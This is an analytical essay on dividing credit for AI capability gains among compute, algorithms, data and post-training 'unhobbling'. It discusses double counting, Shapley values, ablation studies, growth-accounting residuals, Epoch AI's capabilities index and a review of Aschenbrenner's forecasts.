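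Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure itself contains double counting. One of Byrnes's examples is about utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum speed that a training run achieves. A company starts at 60% utilisation. It buys more chips, which can't exchange data quickly enough, so utilisation drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%.

If the company doubled its number of chips, its useful compute doubled. The engineers' work was necessary, since the gain would have been only 1.33x without it. But someone who counts 2x for the chips and 1.5x for the engineering gets 3x. If this happened every year for seven years, the engineering would seem to have contributed 17x, even though utilisation was the same at the end as at the start.

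Byrnes's other example is a new chip that can work with less precise numbers. Engineers adapt the training method to use these numbers without losing much performance, and costs fall by 1.3x. An outside analyst would already count this as better hardware, because the new chip performs more operations per dollar. Counting it as algorithmic progress too would make the 1.3x gain look like 1.7x.

One commenter's figures support part of this argument. Published utilisation was 30% for a 2019 system on a single chip, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and between 38% and 55% for several large runs in 2024 and 2025. Engineers have mostly offset the difficulties of larger clusters. The net improvement over six years was less than 2x, so utilisation can't explain a steady gain of 4x a year unless someone counts each recovery and ignores the drop before it.

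These figures don't show that Amodei counted this way. Byrnes infers it mainly from the size of the total, since 4x a year for seven years would be about 16,000x. Commenters objected that Amodei was guessing the current rate and had said progress had probably sped up. Byrnes accepted that this might be true to a small extent, but still thought Amodei's description implied at least 3,000x over seven years. Three 10x multipliers would give 1,000x before counting any smaller ones.

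The commenters' reading fits Amodei's words better. If the rate was 1.68x a year until 2020 and then rose steadily to 4x by 2025, the seven-year total would be only about 330x. Amodei also calls 4x a historical trend, but the years he mentions are 2023 and 2024. Faster recent progress is plausible, because AI companies now employ many more researchers. Byrnes's examples are therefore better as a warning about how people use the 4x figure than as proof that Amodei was wrong.

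Another commenter pointed out that hardware and software are hard to separate, because engineers have to rewrite some code to use the features of each new generation of chips. An analyst can still avoid counting the gain twice by starting with one measured total and dividing it up. Byrnes does this with nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and seven years later nanochat cost $73, a fall of roughly 600x. Byrnes suggests 6x for cheaper hardware, 5x for better learning algorithms, 2.5x for optimisations to the code and 8x for better data. These factors are guesses, but they have to multiply to 600. If better data was worth 16x, the other three together can account for only half as much as Byrnes suggests.

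## Dividing credit between improvements that depend on each other

Starting from one measured total prevents double counting, but it doesn't always settle how to divide the total. When two improvements reinforce each other, part of the gain appears only if a developer uses both, and an analyst can credit that part to either one.

Here are invented test scores for a small and a large model, with and without chain-of-thought prompting:

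| | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10 | 12 |
| Large model | 30 | 50 |

Chain of thought and more compute together raise the score from 10 to 50, a gain of 40 points. An analyst who adds compute first credits 20 points to compute (10 to 30) and 20 to chain of thought (30 to 50). An analyst who adds chain of thought first credits 2 points to chain of thought (10 to 12) and 38 to compute (12 to 50). Chain of thought therefore gets half of the gain in the first account and 5% in the second, although both analysts use the same four scores and neither counts anything twice.

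Compute alone adds 20 points, and chain of thought alone adds 2. The other 18 points appear only when both are present. Real models often show this pattern, because larger ones usually benefit more from chain of thought.

The formula for effective compute, E = A × C, avoids the problem by assuming that algorithmic efficiency, A, is the same at every scale. If better methods always cut the compute needed by a factor of 3, they add about half an order of magnitude (OOM) whether an analyst counts them before or after a tenfold increase in compute. The order matters if A changes with C, or if the analyst divides credit for a gain in test score instead of a gain in OOMs.

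### The Shapley value

One solution is to average over the possible orders. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, gives each factor

φ = (1 / n!) × (sum, over all orders, of the gain when that factor arrives)

where n is the number of factors and n! is the number of orders in which they can arrive. In the example there are two orders, so chain of thought gets (20 + 2) / 2 = 11 points and compute gets (20 + 38) / 2 = 29.

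*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) lists several attractive properties of the Shapley value. The shares always add up to the total gain, and two factors that contribute equally in every situation get equal shares. If an analyst adds two test scores together, each factor's share of the combined gain is the sum of its shares of the separate gains. The Shapley value is the only method that has all these properties and also gives no credit to a factor that never changes the result.

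The Shapley value doesn't show what would have happened without one of the factors. It credits chain of thought with 11 points and the extra compute with 29, but chain of thought alone would have added 2 points and the extra compute alone would have added 20. The other 18 points need both factors, and splitting them equally, as the Shapley value does, is a reasonable convention but not a fact about the models.

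The shares also depend on how the analyst defines the factors. Suppose the large model has more parameters and more training data, and neither helps without the other. If the analyst treats them as separate factors, there are six orders in which to add the three factors. Chain of thought adds 20 points in the two orders where it comes last and 2 points in the other four, so its average contribution falls from 11 points to 8, even though no score has changed.

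The split also depends on the unit used to measure the gain. Chain of thought gets about 28% of the gain in percentage points but 24% in log-odds. The difference is small here, but it can be larger when scores are close to 0% or 100%, because log-odds stretch the ends of the scale.

### Shares in image recognition and text prediction

A Shapley calculation needs a score for every combination of old and new factors, including models that nobody trained. For example, nobody trained a 2012 image-recognition model with the compute of a 2022 one. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the missing scores by fitting an equation to a dataset of models tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

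accuracy = σ(effective compute) × σ(effective data)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Effective compute and effective data, both on logarithmic scales, rise with the actual amount of compute or data and with the model's release year. The researchers then averaged over the six orders in which compute, data and algorithms could have improved.

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
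|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet50 | 65% | 35% | no increase |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI's summary of the study gives overall shares of roughly 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data. Using log-odds hardly changed the results. For the progress from AlexNet to ViT-e, for example, it lowered the share for algorithms from 42% to 40%.

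The equation's assumptions matter more than the choice between points and log-odds. "Algorithms" means whatever the equation associates with a later release date. A year of progress adds the same amount to effective compute at every scale, so the equation can't identify a method that helps large models more. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 months for how long better algorithms take to double effective compute.

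In a 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues divided the predicted fall in perplexity among four factors: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, they attributed 81% of the fall to the two scaling factors and 19% to the two efficiency factors. Across all the pairs of models they compared, scaling accounted for roughly 60–95% and efficiency for 5–40%.

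Algorithms get a larger share if an analyst counts OOMs of effective compute instead. Ho and colleagues extrapolate that algorithms contributed a 22,000x gain between 2014 and 2023, or 4.3 OOMs. Training compute grew about a million-fold, or 6 OOMs, so algorithms get 42% of the total.

One comparison is between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 transformer. Parameter scaling gets 79% of the credit, although the network design changed completely. The main equation has no term for network design, so algorithms get credit for only two years of average progress.

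When Ho and colleagues added a term for the transformer, they estimated its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) at 7.2x, with a 95% interval of 3.3x to 45.7x. They warned that this could be too low, because the transformer may also have made it easier to use large amounts of compute effectively. Some of the credit for scaling would then depend on the transformer, just as some of the credit for compute in the invented example depends on chain of thought.

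### Where the 22,000x came from

Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind the 22,000x gain. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They swapped one component of a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer for an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

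Most components made little difference. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range saved 1.87x, and a newer way of representing word order saved 1.44x. A newer activation function, the calculation each artificial neuron performs, saved 1.17x. Changes to how the learning rate falls during training saved less than 1.05x.

At this small scale, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, together improved efficiency by less than 10x. From published research, they estimated that innovations they hadn't tested, such as mixture-of-experts designs, added less than another 10x. The total was under 100x, far short of 22,000x.

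They then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a curve to each design's best results:

L − 1.9 = a × C^(−b)

L is the loss, C is pre-training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The constant b was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer improves faster as compute grows. The transformer's advantage, measured as the ratio of the compute the LSTM needs to the compute the transformer needs for the same loss, grows in proportion to C^0.39, because 0.093 / 0.067 − 1 = 0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

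In the first version of the paper, the advantage was 6.3x at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, later revised to 7.9x and 29x. By contrast, an older transformer without the newer components had nearly the same b as the modern one, so those components seem to help about equally at every scale.

A change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data also matters more at larger scales. An influential 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on more parameters. In 2022, the developers of a model called Chinchilla found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. Using a formula instead of training models, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the benefit of this change is about 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOP but more than 9x at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

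### Why more compute can look like better algorithms

A transformer can appear to become a better algorithm relative to LSTMs just because it is trained with more compute. If a lab trains the same transformer design with ten times as much compute, an LSTM would need about 24 times as much compute to match the new model as to match the old one. Dividing by the tenfold increase leaves an apparent 2.4x gain in algorithmic efficiency.

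The transformer's growing advantage also makes the order matter when an analyst counts OOMs. Suppose a lab moves from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP to a transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Based on the figures in the first version of the paper, an LSTM would need 26 × 30 = 780 times the original compute to match the transformer, a total gain of 2.9 OOMs.

| Method of dividing credit | Transformer | More compute |
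|---|---|---|
| Change the design first | 0.8 OOM | 2.1 OOMs |
| Add compute first | 1.4 OOMs | 1.5 OOMs |
| Shapley value | 1.1 OOMs | 1.8 OOMs |

The disagreement grows with the range of compute. The first version of the paper extrapolated to a total algorithmic gain of 21,400x over an LSTM by 2025. Switching to the transformer contributed 846x and Chinchilla's rule nearly 10x. Together they made up 91% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

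Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that the same innovations give only a 155x gain if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Over the eight years from 2017, this lengthens the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency from about 7 months to about 13. Most of the 155x comes from the transformer, so progress since then at fixed compute has been slower still.

### The extrapolation to 10²³ FLOP

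The weakest part of this argument is its extrapolation from small experiments to the largest models. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, objects that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the extrapolation goes to 10²³. The transformer's advantage might grow faster or slower outside the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and nobody has trained an LSTM with close to 10²³ FLOP to check.

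Small errors in the curves also have large effects on the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two values of b by 25% in each direction, while keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP the same. Their revised estimate of the total gain by 2023 is 3,360x, but with these changes it ranged from 485x to 35,860x. In every case, the transformer and Chinchilla's rule still accounted for most of the gain.

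The choice of LSTM could bias the result in either direction. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have kept up for longer. For example, turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the other hand, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers may have a larger advantage on longer ones.

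It is also unclear how much of the 22,000x remains unexplained. The first version of the paper accounted for 6,930x between 2012 and 2023, a figure also given in Gundlach and colleagues' 2026 conference abstract. The revised total of 3,360x leaves a gap of 6.5x, but Ho and colleagues' 22,000x covers only 2014 to 2023. At 2.83x a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues attribute to that study, progress over the full 11 years would be about 93,000x, leaving a gap of nearly 28x. Better data could explain some of this gap. The rate may also be too high, as Whitfill argued.

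Scale can't explain all recent progress either. Ho notes that AI capabilities improved over the year before his February 2026 post without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more likely cause. The experiments show that the transformer's advantage grows with compute at small scales, but they are much weaker evidence for any particular total at 10²³ FLOP.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent methods

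Sanderson and colleagues call methods that help at every scale compute-independent and methods that help mainly at large scale compute-dependent. Multi-query attention, for example, is compute-dependent and reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was rarely a problem, so it became important only as models grew.

Josephson reports that the GPT-2-style models in their experiments had about 165 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for the full GPT-2. The combined CEG of 3.5x came from three compute-independent methods: FlashAttention, layer normalisation and rotary encoding of word order. The compute-dependent methods at best matched the baseline, so the experiments don't show the large gains that the researchers expect at much greater scales.

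The estimates for those gains come from earlier research. The transformer's estimated CEG of 20–50x is based on translation tests from 2017. The lower figure comes from a transformer that took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train and matched an older system that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹. The higher figure comes from comparing a larger transformer with an ensemble, a group of models that produce an answer together. The lower figure is safer because ensembles often use several times as much training compute for a modest improvement.

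Josephson estimates that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. This share depends on the unit used. A 3.5x gain is 7% as large as a 50x gain when the multipliers are compared, but 32% as large when both are measured in orders of magnitude.

Researchers also disagree about which methods belong in which group. Sanderson and colleagues describe the transformer as impractical at low compute, citing speech research in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scales. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's efficiency advantage clearly grew with compute, but it was already about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP.

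Mixture-of-experts designs are another disputed case. Sanderson and colleagues classify them as compute-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues treated their benefit as a constant 2x because the existing evidence was unclear. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, 7x at 10²² FLOP and 20x at 10²⁰. The sizes differ, but in both studies the gain grew with compute, which supports the compute-dependent label.

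Some methods may become less useful with scale. Forethought cites research in which filtering the training data helped at low compute but hurt at high compute. Forethought argues, however, that reasoning training probably works better at larger scales, because a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes. No study has yet measured how the CEG of reasoning training changes with compute, the way Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

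### Combining several techniques

Two techniques with CEGs of 2 and 3 may not have a combined CEG of 6. Gundlach and colleagues tested this for pre-training by replacing four modern components of a transformer at once. The four separate gains multiply to 3.55x, but the measured combined gain was 1.33x. When they included the switch from LSTMs, the predicted gain was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x.

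The size of the gap for the four components is uncertain. The 1.33x comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, but comparing individual training runs gives 2.7x, which is much closer to the prediction.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a modern car with a Model T engine might perform worse than the original Model T, because the engine doesn't suit the other parts. Similarly, removing one component from a modern model can do extra damage, because developers chose the other components to work with it. An ablation measures how much a component contributes when it is added last. In the invented example, adding chain of thought last gains 20 points, and adding compute last gains 38. These sum to 58, but the total gain is only 40.

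Adding each improvement separately to the old model instead understates their total gain when the improvements help each other. Chain of thought alone adds 2 points to the small model and extra compute alone adds 20, for a sum of 22, but together they add 40. Combining separately measured gains can therefore overstate or understate the total, depending on which model the analyst starts from.

Davidson and colleagues estimated separate compute-equivalent gains for most of the post-training enhancements in their survey. The combined gain is probably smaller than the product of these estimates, because many of the enhancements fix some of the same mistakes. Suppose a model answers 40 out of 100 mathematics questions correctly. Chain of thought alone would fix 20 of its 60 mistakes and a calculator alone would fix 15, but 10 mistakes are in both groups. Using both techniques would therefore fix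 25 mistakes, 10 fewer than the sum of their separate effects.

If ten times more training compute adds 10 points, chain of thought has a CEG of 100 and the calculator has a CEG of about 32. Their product is about 3,200, but the combined gain of 25 points has a CEG of only about 320.

A good prompt alone gave GPT-3 part of the benefit of InstructGPT's training, which is some evidence that the gains from prompting and training overlap. In Patel and Han's pre-training experiments, the combined gain from better data and better recipes was also smaller than the product of their separate gains.

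Some techniques strengthen each other, though. Reasoning training lets a model make good use of much longer chains of thought, so their combined benefit can exceed the sum of what each would give alone. It is sensible to assume by default that the benefits of a large collection of enhancements overlap, but only testing the whole combination can show the real gain.

### Predicting how much a technique will help

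Testing a technique on every base model would be expensive, and most model families include only three to five sizes. To address this, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) combined data from 77 base models in 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They found that three underlying measures of ability explained about 97% of the variation in the models' scores on standard benchmarks. The most important, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80% alone.

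Within each family, these abilities rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute:

ability = θ × log(C) + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. To put all the models on one scale, Ruan and colleagues calculated how much training compute a Llama 2 model would need to match each one on a given task. This "Llama 2-equivalent" compute is similar to effective compute, with Llama 2's training methods as the baseline.

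They then fitted one S-shaped curve to the models' scores without a technique and another to their scores with it. The vertical gap between the curves is the technique's benefit in points at a given level of ability, and the horizontal gap is the CEG in Llama 2 compute. Both gaps can change with the strength of the base model, so a technique's multiplier doesn't have to be the same for every model.

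Ruan and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, which they left out of the benchmarks they used to measure ability. They fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. The predictions were accurate both with and without chain-of-thought prompting. Predictions from training compute or model size alone were less reliable.

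The benefit of chain of thought grew quickly with the base model's ability, while the benefit of self-consistency (majority voting over several chains of thought) grew much more slowly. General knowledge and programming ability were especially important for chain of thought, but better common sense didn't necessarily increase its benefit. Two models with the same training compute can therefore gain different amounts from the same prompt.

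Curves like these can supply missing scores for a Shapley calculation, such as how well a stronger base model would do without chain of thought. But the researchers tested self-consistency only on top of chain of thought, so their results can't show whether the combined gain from the two techniques is smaller than the product of their separate gains. They also tested only ways of prompting and sampling from base models, and the benefits of RLHF or reasoning training may follow different curves.

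## Unexplained gains labelled as unhobbling

The Shapley value and similar methods divide a gain among causes that an analyst has already identified. Part of the gain, called the residual, often remains after the analyst subtracts the effects of all measured causes. Giving the residual a name such as "unhobbling" can make an unknown cause sound known.

### The residual in economics

Economists have dealt with this problem since the 1950s in growth accounting, which divides a country's economic growth among its causes. They start with the growth in output and subtract what extra labour and capital can explain:

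residual = output growth − (labour's share × growth in labour) − (capital's share × growth in capital)

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to workers and to owners of capital. Suppose output grows 3% a year, hours worked grow 1% and capital grows 3%, with shares of 70% and 30%. Labour then accounts for 0.7 percentage points of growth and capital for 0.9, which leaves a residual of 1.4 points.

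Robert Solow applied this method to the United States in *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957). Output per hour had roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949, and extra capital explained only about an eighth of the increase. Solow called the rest "technical change", a phrase he used for anything that let the same inputs produce more, including better education. A year earlier, Moses Abramovitz had described a similar remainder as a "measure of our ignorance".

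Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches argued in *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (1967) that much of the residual came from measuring inputs badly. After they adjusted for workers' education, the prices of capital goods and how heavily firms used their machines, growth in inputs explained 97% of post-war American growth, up from 52%. They accepted a larger residual after Edward Denison criticised some of the adjustments, but the principle that measuring inputs better can shrink the residual still held. In the invented example, if better education adds the equivalent of 1% a year to labour, the residual falls from 1.4 points to 0.7, although the economy's growth is unchanged.

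### The cost of matching GPT-2

Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency are also residuals, because researchers subtract the effect of compute from total progress and attribute the rest to better methods. Unhobbling can be a separate remainder only if the efficiency estimate excludes post-training, as estimates based on prediction loss do. Any error in that estimate then changes the remainder attributed to unhobbling.

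Better data can also be a label for unexplained gains. For example, Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into hardware (6x), learning algorithms (5x), optimisations (2.5x) and data (8x). The first three multiply to 75x, and the 8x for data is exactly what is left over (600 / 75).

Byrnes has independent reasons to think data mattered. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit, while nanochat, the newer model, learned from carefully selected educational material. The comparison also uses reasoning and knowledge tasks, where such material should help. These reasons support a large contribution from data, but not the specific figure of 8x. Byrnes also notes that newer chips suit transformers better in ways that their advertised speed may not reflect. If that accounted for 2x, the contribution from data would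 fall to 4x, just as better measurement of capital shrank the economists' residual.

Patel and Han's experiments provide a rough check because they measured the effect of data directly. Six years of better data had the same effect as a 12x increase in compute, and data and training recipes together were equivalent to about 15x. Byrnes's figures for data and learning algorithms multiply to 40x. The experiments suggest that some of the 40x may have come from other sources, but they don't refute the sketch because the benchmarks and training methods differ. Gundlach and colleagues have a similar residual, the part of the 22,000x gain that they couldn't trace to particular innovations.

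### The faster rise of Epoch AI's index

The largest recent gain that people might attribute to unhobbling is a change in the speed of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, using the method that Ho, Denain and colleagues developed. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examines 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fits two connected straight lines to the 17 models that set a new record, testing 5,000 possible dates for the change in slope. In the best fit, the record rises 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. Across repeated resamples of the data, the two-line fit beat a single straight line 90% of the time on one standard measure and about 80% on another.

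Suppose a forecaster had assumed that compute and algorithmic efficiency would together keep adding 8 points a year. That assumption would leave the other 7 points unexplained, and the forecaster might be tempted to label them "unhobbling" because reasoning models arrived in the same year.

The date seems to count against this explanation. The 90% interval for the change runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, but OpenAI did not release o1-preview until 12 September. However, the researchers required their two lines to meet, so a sudden jump would make the change look earlier than it was. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) drops this requirement and allows separate lines for reasoning models and other models. It compares eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. Separate lines did best overall on three of four capability measures, and reasoning models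 showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

A later Epoch AI analysis, using data from September 2026, found that the record rose 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 among the others. If the reasoning line is extended backwards, it crosses the other in about February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out. A break in April 2024 is therefore compatible with a jump in September 2024.

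Scores for individual models give more direct support. DeepSeek built R1 by giving V3's base model reasoning training, and released it less than a month after V3. R1 scored 139.7 on the index and V3 scored 133.1, a gap equal to more than a year's progress at the slower rate. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.6 points above the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which probably had the same base model. These comparisons come close to testing the same model with and without reasoning training, although the reasoning models' scores also benefit from longer thinking.

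But models without reasoning training improved faster in 2024 too. In the September data, the best score among them was 126.2 in March 2023, 126.5 in February 2024 and 137.6 by February 2025. The early scores are uncertain, since the 90% interval for the original GPT-4 is 121 to 130. GPT-4 was also far ahead of most rivals at its release, so the flat first year may partly reflect the time they took to catch up. Even so, reasoning training can't directly explain the 11-point rise in the second year. Better data, better post-training and more pre-training compute are possible causes.

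*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on LessWrong, raises the same difficulty with METR's time horizons. It describes a fit in which the faster trend starts in February or March 2024 and includes several models without built-in chains of thought. RLHF matches the timing even less well, because OpenAI had already used it for InstructGPT in 2022. The date depends on the fit, though, since Epoch AI's analysis put the change in METR's data in October 2024.

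The effect of reasoning training is also hard to separate from that of other changes made at about the same time. Within a few months, developers expanded reinforcement learning (RL), gave models more inference compute and trained them to produce reasoning tokens. Epoch AI treats every model after GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a reasoning model, so for those models its comparison can't distinguish the effect of reasoning training from that of other improvements.

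The kind of task matters as well. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* acknowledges that METR's tasks cover only coding, and uses the Epoch Capabilities Index as a check. The check is only partial, because the three measures on which progress sped up, including the index, are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have focused on these subjects, where a program can often check the answers. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth measure, which is based on WeirdML, a set of unusual coding tasks that models get only five attempts at and no outside tools for. This result is uncertain, because only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models.

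There is therefore good evidence that reasoning training and longer thinking produced a one-off jump. The evidence that they also caused the steeper trend that followed is much weaker. That trend may come from larger RL budgets, more inference compute, better data or improved methods. Some of these belong under compute, so calling the whole acceleration unhobbling would misclassify them.

### Claude Fable 5.2

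Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, raises the same question for a single model. It scored 174 on the index, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, 5 points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's September trend projected about 168 for a new record that week, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. The score was therefore about 6 points above the projection, at the top of the interval.

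Some of the 6 points may come from a change in the index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a 4 November report on moving the index to a Bayesian model, which combines the scores using a different statistical method. The September trend used the old method, so the 174 may not be on quite the same scale. Chance is another possibility, because about one new record in 20 should land above a 90% interval even if the trend is right.

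If a real improvement remains after these corrections, outsiders would need information that Anthropic would have to supply:

| Possible cause | What outsiders would need to know |
|---|---|
| More training compute | FLOP for pre-training and for RL, compared with earlier Claude models |
| Better pre-training methods or data | How the new base model compares with an older one trained with the same compute |
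| Better post-training | Scores from the same base model with the old and new post-training methods, using equal compute |
| Longer thinking | Scores at several fixed limits on the number of tokens |
| Tools or scaffold | Scores for the same model in the old and new setups |

Companies rarely publish such comparisons, and even outside assessors have limited access. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR thinks the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. The summary also reports that Anthropic cancelled a further check, on how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR could reach a conclusion. Even that check wouldn't have separated pre-training from RL. For now, Fable 5.2's extra points are most accurately labelled "unexplained".

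### What Aschenbrenner predicted

Aschenbrenner used unhobbling to predict future gains as well as to explain past ones. In June 2024, he named three improvements that he expected to turn chatbots into something like remote coworkers by 2027.

| Improvement | What he expected | What happened | Size predicted in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer thinking | Perhaps a small amount of RL would teach models to plan, correct errors and work through long problems | OpenAI released o1-preview three months later | Only as a conditional estimate |
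| Using a computer | Models would operate a computer as a person does, including its apps and messages | Anthropic released an early version in October 2024, and OpenAI released one in January 2025 | No |
| Onboarding | Models would learn about a company as a new employee does, for example through very long context | Partly arrived: models can read a company's files and keep notes between sessions | No |

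Aschenbrenner's prediction about longer thinking was impressively specific. He suggested that models already had most of the necessary abilities and needed only a few extra skills, which fits the small amount of RL used to train the first reasoning models. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) credits him with predicting a kind of model that did not yet exist.

The idea wasn't entirely Aschenbrenner's own. He noted that people were already working on it and cited a paper. He had also worked at OpenAI until that spring, and he lists San Francisco gossip among the sources for his essays. Dubach accepts that people in the city's AI industry had better information than outsiders, but argues that longer thinking was not yet the consensus inside the labs. But Aschenbrenner published the prediction before the models came out, so he can't have invented the category to explain their scores.

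He was much less specific about size. He estimated from the board game Hex that 4 OOMs of inference compute would be worth 3 OOMs of pre-training compute, if language models followed the same pattern. At that ratio, thinking for 30 times as long would be worth about 13x more pre-training compute. This is close to Ho and Berg's estimate of roughly 10x for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose chains of thought could be up to 30 times as long. The match is only weak support for his ratio, because most of their results ranged from 1x to 100x and included the benefit of the training itself.

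Aschenbrenner also gave no date by which the full 4 OOMs would arrive. He compared 2 OOMs more thinking to half a workday of human effort, 3 OOMs to a workweek and 4 OOMs to several months. According to Globaia, METR's time horizon had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. That is between half a workday and a workweek, but better base models also lengthen the horizon, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from longer thinking.

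Computer use is easier to recognise than to measure. OpenAI's first computer-using agent completed 87% of tasks on one web-browsing benchmark and 58% on another, but Aschenbrenner did not predict a score to compare these with. Onboarding is even harder to judge because he described a goal but no test for it. The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on the two ARC-AGI-3 setups suggests that a model's ability to build on earlier work still depends heavily on the software around it.

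### A yearly rate added later

A June 2025 retrospective on LessWrong attributes to Aschenbrenner, in quotation marks, a forecast of about half an OOM a year from unhobbling. It lists this alongside the half-OOM rates he did give for compute and algorithmic efficiency. In his chapter on these trends, he wrote only that the gains from unhobbling were at least roughly similar in magnitude to the other two. A reader could reasonably infer half an OOM from that, but it would be the reader's estimate. The retrospective also gives a combined total of about 1 OOM a year for all three parts, although three half-OOMs make 1.5. Aschenbrenner's rate of 1 OOM a year is for base models, without unhobbling.

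The retrospective estimates that unhobbling contributed 0.56 OOM a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9, and concludes that the supposed target was reasonable. It describes the calculation as heuristic and acknowledges that combining the gains this way is not rigorous.

A bigger problem is that the evidence includes ratios of test scores, which are not ratios of compute. For example, RL raised DeepSeek R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, which the retrospective counts as a 4.5x jump. The equivalent increase in pre-training compute could be much larger or smaller than 4.5x. If the model had started at 50%, no technique could have produced a ratio above 2, however large the equivalent increase in compute.

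Dubach avoids this mistake by describing compute and efficiency as each growing by half an order of magnitude a year, and treating unhobbling as a separate set of discrete gains. This is closer to what Aschenbrenner wrote, but it gives forecasters no number to use for unhobbling.

### Whether "hobbled" can explain any failure

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a more basic objection. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a smart high-school student and attributed most of its failures to the ways it was still hobbled. The critic argues that this protects the comparison from counterexamples, because Aschenbrenner can explain any failure by saying the ability is there but hidden. The critic accepts that chain-of-thought prompting and scaffolds improve models, but sees no reason to expect exponential gains from them.

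A commenter replied that analysts can express unhobbling as equivalent training compute. The commenter agreed that such estimates are rough, but said this doesn't make the improvement imaginary.

The claim that a model is hobbled is too vague to test until someone names the obstacle and removes it. METR found that post-training, tools and scaffolding raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% to 38% on the same set of tasks, so much of the base model's poor performance was fixable. But the improved agent still failed 62% of the tasks, and the results can't show whether it lacked the ability or METR hadn't found the right fix. Anyone who attributes those failures to hobbling needs to name another fix and try it.

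Aschenbrenner also accepted that unhobbling might not go as far as he expected, leaving the world with expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers. The charge of relabelling a residual therefore doesn't fit his predictions about longer thinking and computer use. It is a better fit for his explanation of GPT-4's remaining failures, and for later accounts that assign a size to the whole category without measuring its parts.

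### What makes the label informative

An analyst who calls a gain unhobbling should name the technique, so that the label is useful. Other researchers can examine a specific technique such as "reasoning training with longer chains of thought", but "post-training improvements" could mean almost anything that happened after pre-training.

The analyst also needs an ablation that keeps the base model and, where possible, the inference compute the same. Otherwise, a stronger base model or a larger token budget could explain the gain. Because techniques interact, the analyst should report the full setup.

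Finally, analysts should predict the size of a gain before seeing the total it is meant to explain. If an analyst sees a 6-point residual and then estimates that a new training method added 6 points, the match is no evidence for the estimate. If an earlier experiment had predicted 4 points, the analyst could credit the method with about 4 and leave the other 2 unexplained. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) similarly states in advance what evidence would change each of its verdicts on Aschenbrenner's wider forecasts.

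| Gain | Named technique? | Tested with and without it? | Size predicted beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting on school mathematics problems (Ruan and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for larger models left out of the fit |
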